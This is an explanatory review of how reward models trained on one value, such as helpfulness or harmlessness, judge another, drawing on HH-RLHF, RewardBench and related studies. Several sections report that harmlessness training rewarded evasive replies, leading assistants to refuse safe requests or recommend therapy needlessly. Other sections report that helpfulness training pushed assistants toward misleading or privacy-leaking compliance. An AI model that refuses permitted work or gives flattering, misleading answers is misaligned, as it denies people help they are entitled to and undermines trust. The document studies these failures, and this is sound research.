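# Whether learned judgments about one value carry over to judging another

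## What it means for a reward model trained on one value to judge another

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in place of human judges because training an assistant takes far more judgments than people could supply. The model learns what counts as good from comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers by some standard, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. A value here means one such standard. A reward model will score any text, even when the standard that matters is not the one it learned. People who train assistants need to know whether such a score is informative, uninformative or misleading. Psychologists had already asked a similar question about people, whether they judge lies, injuries and impure acts by one standard or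 by several.

### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. People find it easier to compare two answers than to give each a calibrated rating, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The model begins as a copy of a language model, a network that has already learned from text to predict the next word. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain that developers usually replace the last layers, which predict words, with a layer that has one output, the score. The score therefore draws on what the network learned earlier. This is one reason to expect transfer, since a language model may separate true statements from false ones before it is trained on any preference pairs.

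To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

P(first preferred) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

The difference s₁ − s₂ is the margin. Training lowers a penalty, the Bradley–Terry loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose:

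loss = log(1 + exp(s_rejected − s_chosen)).

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer gives four steps and a water temperature, and the other just suggests washing the shirt. A labeler marks the first as more helpful, and a half-trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the model gives the first answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69 of being preferred, and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the second answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17. Training pushes on the margin in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer, so the push would be more than twice as strong in the second case (0.69 against 0.31). Once the margin in favor of the chosen answer reaches 2, the loss is down to 0.13 and further training on the pair changes the model little.

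The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The margins of two reward models can't be compared either, because each model has its own scale, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The usual measure is therefore pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the marked answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

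Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss yields the Bradley–Terry scores closest to the labelers' actual choice probabilities, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the training data. There is no guarantee for comparisons that never appear. If no training pair sets a candid answer against an equally helpful but flattering one, the loss is the same whichever of the two the model would score higher. Which one it scores higher then depends on the network's starting point and on which features of the text happened to predict the labels. The theory therefore does not determine whether judgment on one value will carry over to another, and people have had to find out by experiment.

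### What the scores do to an assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores answers that the assistant, called the policy, writes to a set of prompts. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. No person reads the individual answers in this loop. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that uses the same scores without further training. The assistant writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

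Both procedures search for high scores, so it matters how the reward model's scores relate to values it wasn't trained on. Suppose a reward model learned only helpfulness. If its scores are unrelated to honesty, RLHF doesn't push the assistant toward honest answers, and honesty drifts with whatever else raises the score. If dishonest answers generally score higher, each round of training tends to make the assistant less honest while the reward rises, which looks like progress to a developer watching the reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and found that reward models trained mainly on one tended to give higher scores to answers that were worse on the other.

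### Kinds of transfer

Transfer is a judge's performance on a value it did not learn. Transfer is positive when pairwise accuracy on that value is above chance, absent when it is at chance, and negative when it is below chance.

On a test of 100 pairs, random guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 45% on a test that small is not evidence of negative transfer. An accuracy of 100% is also often impossible. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on several older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because the people who labeled them disagreed with one another, so 62% on such a set might be close to the highest achievable accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore with a judge trained on the second value itself and tested on the same pairs.

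A change of value is also different from a change of subject area. For a reward model trained to judge the helpfulness of medical answers, judging the helpfulness of tax advice is a change of subject, and judging the honesty of medical answers is a change of value. If an experimenter tests the model on the honesty of tax advice and accuracy falls to 50%, they can't tell which change caused the drop. Many published comparisons have this flaw to some degree, because the prompts used to test one value, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, rarely resemble the prompts used to test another.

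### A judge with no grasp of the second value

Even with the subject held fixed, a good score can come from the test set alone. For a pair of answers, the true margin on a value is how much better the first answer is by that value. Suppose that across the test set, the true margins on two values, A and B, follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation r. How often will a judge that is perfect on A but takes no account of B agree with B's labels?

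It agrees whenever the two margins have the same sign. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short geometric proof of the result, known as Sheppard's formula. Write the A margin as G and the B margin as rG + √(1 − r²)·G′, where G and G′ are independent standard normal variables. The point (G, G′) then lies in a uniformly random direction from the origin. The sign of the A margin depends on which side of a line through the origin the vector (1, 0) falls, where the line is perpendicular to that random direction; the sign of the B margin depends in the same way on the vector (r, √(1 − r²)). The signs differ exactly when the line passes between the two vectors. The angle between them is arccos(r), so this happens with probability arccos(r)/π, and the signs agree with probability

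1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The table shows this for four correlations. Its last column gives the average effect on B when the same judge picks the best of 16 answers by A, assuming the answers' qualities on A and B also have correlation r. The effect is r times the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, which is about 1.77.

| Correlation r between the A and B margins | Agreement with B's labels | Average change in B from picking the best of 16 by A |
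|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | −0.88 standard deviations |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | +0.88 standard deviations |
| 0.9 | 86% | +1.59 standard deviations |

The judge is the same in every row and has no information about B. By the same formula, such a judge would reach 70% accuracy on B if the test set had a correlation of 0.59, so 70% accuracy on an untrained value does not by itself show that a judge has learned anything about that value. Disagreement among labelers can also lower the measured accuracy. If a third of B's labels were wrong at random, the 67% in the table would fall to about 56%, with no change in the judge or the answers.

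The 70% accuracy on B is useful if the mix of answers in use matches the test set, because a judge of A then helps to select for B. But this help lasts only as long as A and B stay correlated, and RLHF produces answers unlike those in the test set. Once the policy finds answers that are strong on A and weak on B, the judge of A is no longer an accurate guide to B.

A better test uses pairs in which the two values vary independently. The experimenter can collect 100 pairs where the more helpful answer is also the more honest one and 100 where it is the less honest one, then report how often the reward model prefers the more honest answer in each group. A model that judged only helpfulness would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. If a model gets 95% and 35% instead, its scores mostly follow helpfulness, but honesty also affects them. A noisy judge of helpfulness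 alone that got 95% on the first group would get only about 5% on the second. Another option is to use pairs of equally helpful answers that differ only in honesty.

Independence from A does not rule out every shortcut. Earlier work that Lambert and colleagues cite found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. If the honest answers in a test happen to be longer, a reward model that simply favors length will appear to favor honesty. Accuracy on well-separated pairs can show that scores respond to the second value, but not whether the network uses the same internal features for both values. Even if it does, that doesn't show that it grasps the second value, since a shared feature may still push the score the wrong way on one of them.

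### The RewardBench benchmarks

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from two public test collections. The first, *RewardBench* by Lambert and colleagues, pairs a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. Its Chat section (358 pairs) sets thorough, correct replies to everyday requests against weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and polished answers to a slightly different request. Safety (740) tests whether a model scores a refusal higher when a request is dangerous or offensive, and a real answer higher when a harmless request merely contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics and computer code with faulty versions, and Prior Sets gathers about 17,000 pairs from older preference data. The second collection, *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so that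 guessing gives 25%. Its six categories are factuality, precise instruction following (such as a ban on the letter u), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the request) and ties, where a good reward model should score several equally correct answers about alike and above the wrong ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best reached 84.1 and still led the conventional reward models in a comparison published in *Skill-RM* (2026).

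These categories are not quite values. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) counts the chat and reasoning tasks as tests of helpfulness and the safety tasks as tests of harmlessness. That grouping is sensible, but the prompts change along with the standard, so a drop in score from one section to another may reflect either change or both. A high overall score also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a value that the benchmark leaves out. Across 24 reward models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on labeled tests of safety, morality and ethics, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With so few models, the last figure is compatible with no relation, but hardly with a strong positive one.

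The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the assistant it trains is even weaker. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results tracked the benchmark closely (a correlation of 0.87). But when they trained policies by RLHF with 17 reward models, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying the poor reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants, and some high scorers produced bad ones because they were built from a different base model than the policy.

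### Scores below chance

A judge that is right 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because reversing its verdicts would make it right 80% of the time. A judge that is right 50% of the time provides no information. Negative transfer is therefore a sign that the reward model's scores track the second value, or something correlated with it, in the wrong direction.

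Reversing a reward model's verdicts seldom works in practice, because a model that is usually wrong on one set of prompts may be usually right on another. In the RewardBench results, UltraRM-13b was right on 94.8% of the harmless requests with alarming words, which an assistant should answer. It was right on only 18% of 100 dangerous requests and 21% of 100 offensive ones, which an assistant should refuse. Lambert and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model scores responses for helpfulness with little regard to safety. Yet on another set of requests that an assistant should refuse, the same model was right 66.2% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would therefore improve its accuracy on the dangerous and offensive requests but reduce it to about 34% on this other set.

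The format of a test can also push a score below 50%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran a large reward model, INF-ORM-70B, on pairs of everyday situations in which the label marks the more pleasant one. When they used the same stock question as the prompt for every pair, accuracy was 41.7%. When they changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to 69.3%.

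## Reward models trained on helpfulness or on harmlessness alone

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, an early and clear case of negative transfer. Anthropic published their two sets of comparisons, one for each value, which are now known as HH-RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads of the data a month as of October 2026, and more than 500 public reward models trained on it. What those models learned about harmlessness depends a good deal on how the comparisons were made.

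### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness set, they asked for advice or for help with a task such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to get the model to use abusive language or to help with something like a bank robbery, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The harmlessness training data then labeled the other reply as preferred. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on and the red-teaming ones tended to get worse.

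Anthropic let crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness by their own intuitions, without defining either value. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

The two datasets differ in topic as well as in value. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the helpfulness conversations covered topics like cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teaming conversations covered topics like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic they found in both was the exchange between user and assistant.

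### Training on mixtures

For their main experiment, Bai and colleagues built eleven training sets of 42,000 comparisons each, going from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained reward models on each set, in sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on only one value scored far below 50% accuracy on the other.

If the subject matter had only been unfamiliar, the models' accuracy would have been near 50%. It was lower, so they must have been applying something they had learned that favored the wrong replies. Helpfulness training probably taught them to prefer full, obliging replies, and when someone asks how to rob a bank, the fuller reply is usually more harmful.

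Mixing in some of the missing data largely cured the problem, and it did so more easily in larger models. Their average accuracy over the two values climbed steeply as the first portions of the second kind of data came in, and then changed little across the middle of the range. A second experiment kept the data fixed and varied how much the harmlessness comparisons counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss.

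Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply by the matching standard, and that larger networks would be better at the first step. Another of their experiments supports this. They measured how far a network's internal activity on a prompt lay from its typical activity on helpfulness prompts, without showing the detector any red-teaming prompts. In the largest network, a random red-teaming prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised the figure to 94%. Because the two kinds of conversation are easy to tell apart, a model could do well on both values by switching between two separate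 standards. High accuracy on both would therefore not show that judgment had carried over from one value to the other.

The conflict does not arise with every pair of standards. Bai and colleagues also mixed their data with an older set of human comparisons of summaries, reformatted as conversations. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on both tasks as models trained on either one alone. The experiment does not show whether a reward model trained only on summaries could recognize harm.

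Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not teach the models to judge honesty reliably, even though the workers were told to reward honest replies. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic researchers wrote to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the best reward model was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for people. Its three most confident errors were all about honesty, and in each it scored a detailed but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

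### Fifty-four smaller models, task by task

Tanwar and Atanasova ran a similar experiment on the same data with public networks, and tested the resulting reward models on a much wider range of tasks. They used three sizes of GPT-2, released in 2019, and three sizes of the newer SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each network separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both, with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models. The models trained on a single value were right on 69% to 75% of held-out comparisons for that value.

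The table gives average accuracies on some of the RewardBench test sets. AlpacaEval and LLMBar contain ordinary requests for testing how well assistants and their judges handle instructions. XSTest contains requests with alarming words.

| Test set | The better answer | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | comes from a much stronger assistant | 18% | 87% | 88% |
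| AlpacaEval Length | comes from a stronger assistant, with similar average length | 38% | 79% | 77% |
| LLMBar Natural | follows the instruction better | 44% | 61% | 57% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | answers the actual request; the other answers a similar one | 74% | 23% | 21% |
| LLMBar Manual | avoids a trap that a person wrote by hand | 65% | 21% | 21% |
| Refusals Dangerous | refuses | 96% | 0.2% | 42% |
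| XSTest, should refuse | refuses | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| XSTest, should respond | answers | 6% | 91% | 64% |

In AlpacaEval Easy, the better answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, an early and much weaker assistant. The harmlessness models picked the better answer only 17.8% of the time. Setting the arcsine formula from the previous section, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, equal to 0.178 gives arcsin(r) = −0.322π, so r is about −0.85. In the formula's ideal case, helpfulness and harmlessness would need that correlation across these pairs to produce this result. Using such a judge to pick the best of 16 answers would lower the helpfulness of the chosen answer by about 1.5 standard deviations.

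The correlation of −0.85 can hardly reflect real harmlessness, because the requests in AlpacaEval are everyday ones and neither answer is likely to hurt anybody. A judge that scored answers only on harm would find little difference between the two and end up near 50%. The figure must therefore describe the relation between helpfulness and whatever else the models learned from the harmlessness comparisons.

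### Refusal as a stand-in for harmlessness

On XSTest, the models trained on harmlessness or helpfulness alone gave little sign of separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. XSTest includes both requests that should be refused and requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A rule that always scored a refusal above an answer would get 100% on the requests that should be refused and 0% on those that should be answered. The harmlessness models got 99% and 6%. The opposite rule would get 0% and 100%, and the helpfulness models got 12% and 91%. The mixed models separated the two kinds of request to some extent, with 86% and 64%.

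This is unsurprising given the training data. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that workers had marked as the more harmless of a pair, and sorted them by what the model had done. In 11.8% it refused for a good reason or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5% it failed to answer, for example by repeating the question, producing stray symbols or saying that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. Each conversation had a single reader, so the exact shares are uncertain, but proper refusals were clearly a small minority. In more than half of the "harmless" conversations, the user did not get what they had asked for.

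A reward model can judge much of the harmlessness data correctly by giving higher scores to replies that deliver less. Length may be part of this. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, gives an average reply length of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Anthropic harmlessness data and 88 in the helpfulness data. This difference between the two sets doesn't establish that the preferred reply within a harmlessness pair is the shorter one.

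Few comparisons in Anthropic's data clearly contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one, and the same is true of Meta's safety data. Meta recorded that the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of its safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%.

Assistants show the same preference. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older networks on the Anthropic data with direct preference optimization, which adjusts an assistant using preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. After training on the full data, it refused 61% of the unsafe requests but also 34% of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these rates include replies that apologized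 for not understanding the question.

Refusals also depended on which groups a request mentioned. In a version of XSTest with questions about discrimination, the same assistant refused 92% of safe requests containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". Terms like "older" are more common in the helpfulness conversations. When the researchers removed all training conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 such identity terms, refusals of safe requests fell for almost all the terms, so part of the assistant's apparent judgment about harm was an association between certain words and red teaming.

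Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed the problem early on. They reported that some of their assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and that a reply like "I can't answer that" would probably score very well on a red-teaming prompt. Because the crowdworkers had always chosen the more harmful reply, the data contained hardly any examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the objection and trying to dissuade the person. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) stated outright that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

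*Constitutional AI* replaced the workers' harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that applied a short list of written principles. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting assistants with the older ones, and were told to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. The new assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The paper says this instruction is also why two of the older assistants, one trained for helpfulness alone and the other for both values, did not differ more in harmlessness. So the size of the conflict between the values depends partly on whether the judges consider an evasive reply good. Some conflict would remain under any sensible definition of the two values, since the most useful answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is also dangerous.

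### Why harmlessness training helps on trick questions

The most surprising results in the table are for LLMBar, where harmlessness training seems to have made the models better judges of whether an answer follows instructions, which is a form of helpfulness. On the 319 pairs in LLMBar's four adversarial sets, the harmlessness models were right about 69% of the time and the helpfulness models about 25%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training improves robustness against deceptive or adversarial prompts.

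The way these pairs are built allows another explanation. Lambert and colleagues describe the worse answer as one that looks good on the surface but responds to a slightly different request. For example, if a user asks for a poem about autumn leaves, the worse answer might be an accomplished poem about spring flowers. A judge that prefers polished, substantial answers will often choose it, while a judge with the reverse preference will often reject it without comparing either answer with the request.

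These explanations differ in what they predict for pairs without a trap. A judge that checked answers against instructions should do well on those too, while one that merely marked down impressive answers should do badly wherever the better answer is also the more impressive one. The harmlessness models got 44% on LLMBar Natural, which on 100 pairs is no better than guessing, and 18% on AlpacaEval Easy. Across the three AlpacaEval and five LLMBar sets, their accuracy and that of the helpfulness models add up to 102% on average, close to the 100% expected if one judge always reversed the other's verdicts. The sum ranges from 86% to 117%, so the reversal is rough and the harmlessness models may have learned something more, but the results can be explained without assuming that they understand instructions better.

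For comparison, ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that led the RewardBench ranking in 2024, scored 93% on LLMBar Natural and between 66% and 77% on each adversarial set. Scoring well above chance on both kinds of set is much better evidence that a judge takes the request into account.

The LLMBar result also illustrates how poorly a correlation on one test predicts the correlation on another. By the arcsine formula, the harmlessness models' 74% on LLMBar Neighbor corresponds to a correlation of about +0.69 between their scores and answer quality. The same models' correlation on AlpacaEval Easy, which also tests helpfulness, was −0.85.

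### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons responsible for their models' judgments. A neuron is a unit in a network that produces a number, its activation, in response to a piece of text. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the helpfulness comparisons in the helpfulness models, and over the harmlessness comparisons in the harmlessness models. They took the most active 10% in each case as candidates for that value. To check whether these neurons mattered, they set the neurons' activations to zero, which is called ablation, and tested the models again.

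Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 percentage points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the neurons for one value also inhibit the other.

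But a model's accuracy can rise simply because its existing preference gets weaker. A model that is right 6% of the time has a strong preference that is wrong for the test, so anything that weakens the preference will bring its accuracy closer to 50%. In the harmlessness models, ablation raised accuracy on the XSTest requests that should be answered from 6% to 33%, and lowered it on those that should be refused from 99% to 71%. Across 17 RewardBench sets, the two kinds of single-value model have 34 average accuracies, and ablation moved 33 of them closer to 50%. General damage to a one-sided model would produce the same pattern, whether or not any neurons suppressed the other value.

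The two groups of neurons overlapped by about 50% (the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one), compared with 30% for random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, whereas ablating the neurons specific to one value never reduced it by more than 1.2 points on average. Some of this difference is expected, because a neuron is in both groups only if it is among the most active on both kinds of conversation.

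Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the shared neurons contribute by copying those neurons' activations into the corresponding mixed model, once from the model trained on helpfulness alone and once from the model trained on harmlessness alone. They scored each task +1 if the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The scores averaged −0.50 over the eight harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. Over the 17 helpfulness tasks, they averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09 for randomly chosen neurons, a difference too small to count as a conflict.

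At least on harmlessness tasks, then, the two kinds of training seem to use many of the same neurons to opposite effect. This would make sense if some of those neurons detected refusals, and the rest of the network raised the score for a refusal after one kind of training and lowered it after the other. The experiments did not test this explanation, but they do show that two reward models can share many neurons and still judge replies in opposite ways.

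### What mixing the two values costs

The mixed models raise a further question, which is how much of the single-value models' ability survives when one network has to learn both standards. Tanwar and Atanasova propose a measure called behavioral retention. Let H, S and M be the sets of test pairs that the helpfulness model, the harmlessness model and the mixed model get right. Then

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|.

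This measure is the share of pairs that the mixed model judges correctly, out of those that at least one single-value model judges correctly. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, with some of the lowest values on the adversarial LLMBar sets. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behavior, such as simple refusals, but degrades more specialized behavior.

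When the two single-value judges disagree, retention can be low even if the mixed model has kept everything that helpfulness training taught. Suppose the judges give opposite verdicts on every one of 100 pairs, and the helpfulness model is right on 23 of them. The harmlessness model is then right on the other 77. One of the two has judged each pair correctly, so the denominator is 100 and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. If the mixed model were an exact copy of the helpfulness model, its retention would be 0.23.

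The published numbers come close to this case. On LLMBar Neighbor, retention was 0.24 and the mixed models' accuracy was 21%. The figures were 0.68 and 64% on the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, and 0.87 and 87% on a set of offensive requests. Retention tends to be slightly higher than accuracy because it leaves out the pairs that both single-value models get wrong. The low retention on LLMBar therefore mostly reflects that the mixed models judged ordinary requests much as the helpfulness models did and made the same mistakes.

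How much accuracy the mixed model loses relative to the matching single-value model depends heavily on size. In the SmolLM2 network with 135 million parameters, the harmlessness model averaged 69% on the harmlessness tasks and the mixed model 51%. With 1.7 billion parameters, the averages were 72.5% and 72.1%, and the mixed model was also within about half a point of the helpfulness model on helpfulness tasks. Results on individual harmlessness tasks differed much more at that size. The mixed model was right on 69% of the dangerous requests, while the harmlessness model was right on nearly all of them, but on requests that deserve an answer the mixed model was right 68% of the time and the harmlessness model 4%. For a developer who needs a single reward model, the mixed model is a better judge than one that almost always favors refusal.

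### From small models to large ones

Mixing hurt performance less in the largest SmolLM2 model, which fits what Bai and colleagues found with networks up to 30 times larger. Tanwar and Atanasova's evidence of interference between the two values comes mostly from models that are very small by current standards, so it probably overstates the difficulty for large ones.

Some of the harmlessness models' advantage on trick questions also disappears as the networks grow. On the Focus set of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the helpfulness models scored between 12% and 24% at the five smaller sizes. At 1.7 billion parameters, the helpfulness model scored 42% and the harmlessness model 31%. Larger models still do poorly on the adversarial sets of LLMBar. Lambert and colleagues found that UltraRM-13b got 85% on LLMBar Natural but between 43% and 53% on the adversarial sets, which is near chance,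 though the small helpfulness models had scored far below chance. The larger Starling-RM-34B got 91% on LLMBar Natural but only 31% on LLMBar Neighbor.

Negative transfer between the values themselves does not fade with model size in the same way. Bai and colleagues' larger models lost accuracy more abruptly than the small ones when the last of the other kind of data was removed. An independent example is SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model built to predict which of two answers people will find more helpful. According to *Llama 2*, SteamSHP-XL was right on 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 34.2% of the harmlessness comparisons.

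Meta avoided this result by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with some data for the other value. The safety model, with only about 10% helpfulness data, got 55.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model had a larger share of safety comparisons and public data, and got 71.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, close to the safety model's 74.7%. Since Meta's public data included Anthropic's, these scores reflect direct training on the second value and don't show that judgment on the first carried over.

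Anthropic later tried an approach to harmlessness that relied less on refusals. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes reward models trained only to recognize troubling behavioral traits, such as a stated desire for power. The test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed about which reply was less harmful. The 175-billion-parameter trait model was more accurate than a reward model trained for helpfulness, although accuracy on this test had declined as the trait models grew and got better at recognizing the traits. Doing better than a helpfulness model shows little, because helpfulness training had left Anthropic's earlier models far below chance on harmlessness.

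## Assistants trained on general preferences and tested on bias, truthfulness, privacy and ethics

Nobody labeled the HH-RLHF comparisons separately for stereotyping, privacy or factual accuracy, but training an assistant on them may still change all three. In an early controlled test, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four language models on the comparisons and measured five values at each stage. Errors on a test of ethics fell by almost a third, but the models also agreed with more stereotypes, picked fewer true answers and revealed more private information. The gain on ethics may not be real, because the models would also have made fewer errors if they had only become more likely to answer yes.

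### Supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO

Three of the four models came from Pythia, a family of open models for research, and had 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The fourth was Meta's Llama-7B. Training used about 100,000 comparisons and began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the preferred replies word by word. This stage does not use the rejected replies or a reward model. Li and colleagues then trained two assistants from each fine-tuned model, one by proximal policy optimization (PPO) and one by direct preference optimization (DPO).

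PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The assistant writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the algorithm adjusts the network to increase

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. The second term penalizes answers that have become much more likely than they were, and β sets the size of the penalty. PPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities. The experiment used a public reward model with 6 billion parameters, which was trained on the same comparisons and was right on 69% of held-out pairs.

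DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score for each reply with β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), so a reply scores higher when training has made it more likely. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1, as in this experiment, the preferred reply scores 0.1 · log 4 = 0.14 higher than the rejected one, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

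### The five measurements

| Value | Task | Measure | Average change after PPO or DPO | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | say whether each of 983 acts is morally wrong (all are) | share of "no" answers | down 31% | fine-tuning, then PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypes | say whether it agrees with each of 1,152 biased statements | share of "yes" answers | up 150% | mostly fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | repeat the true answer out of four or five, for 817 questions | accuracy | down 25% | mostly fine-tuning |
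| Privacy | withhold a personal detail, in 1,800 conversations | share of leaks | up 12% | mostly PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw offensive text | worst of five continuations, by an automatic detector | almost none | small rise, then small fall |

The percentages are relative changes. Ethics errors fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%.

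Toxicity hardly changed overall because fine-tuning raised it and PPO and DPO then lowered it. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the preferred replies in the training data, and the detector rated 5.7% of those as highly toxic. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, and a larger share of the rejected replies, 8.6%, were rated highly toxic.

In the privacy test, an instruction marked a kind of information, such as phone numbers, as private. The user then listed several people's numbers and asked for one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons made the models more inclined to comply with the latest request. Complying here meant revealing private information, so one could expect training for helpfulness to worsen performance on this test.

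The truthfulness questions invite common misconceptions, and the model has to repeat one of the listed answers. Before any training, the three Pythia models failed to repeat a listed answer on 2% to 8% of the questions. Li and colleagues don't report this figure for the trained models, so some of the lost accuracy could come from incorrectly formatted answers.

### Saying yes more often

On both the ethics and stereotype tests, the models had to choose between yes and no. Yes was always correct on the ethics test, because all the acts were wrong, and always counted as bias on the stereotype test. A model that always said yes would get a perfect ethics score and the worst possible stereotype score. Training moved the models toward yes on both tests.

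People have a similar tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this bias in surveys.

By a rough calculation, a general shift toward answering yes is more than large enough to explain the gain on ethics. Suppose each question has its own pull toward yes, these pulls are normally distributed, and training adds the same amount to all of them. Raising the share of yes answers on the stereotype test from 40% to 80% requires a shift of 1.1 standard deviations. On the ethics test, where the models started at 43% yes, the same shift would bring them to 82% and cut the errors to 18%. The actual error rate was near 39%, so if the shift was uniform, the models got worse at recognizing wrong acts.

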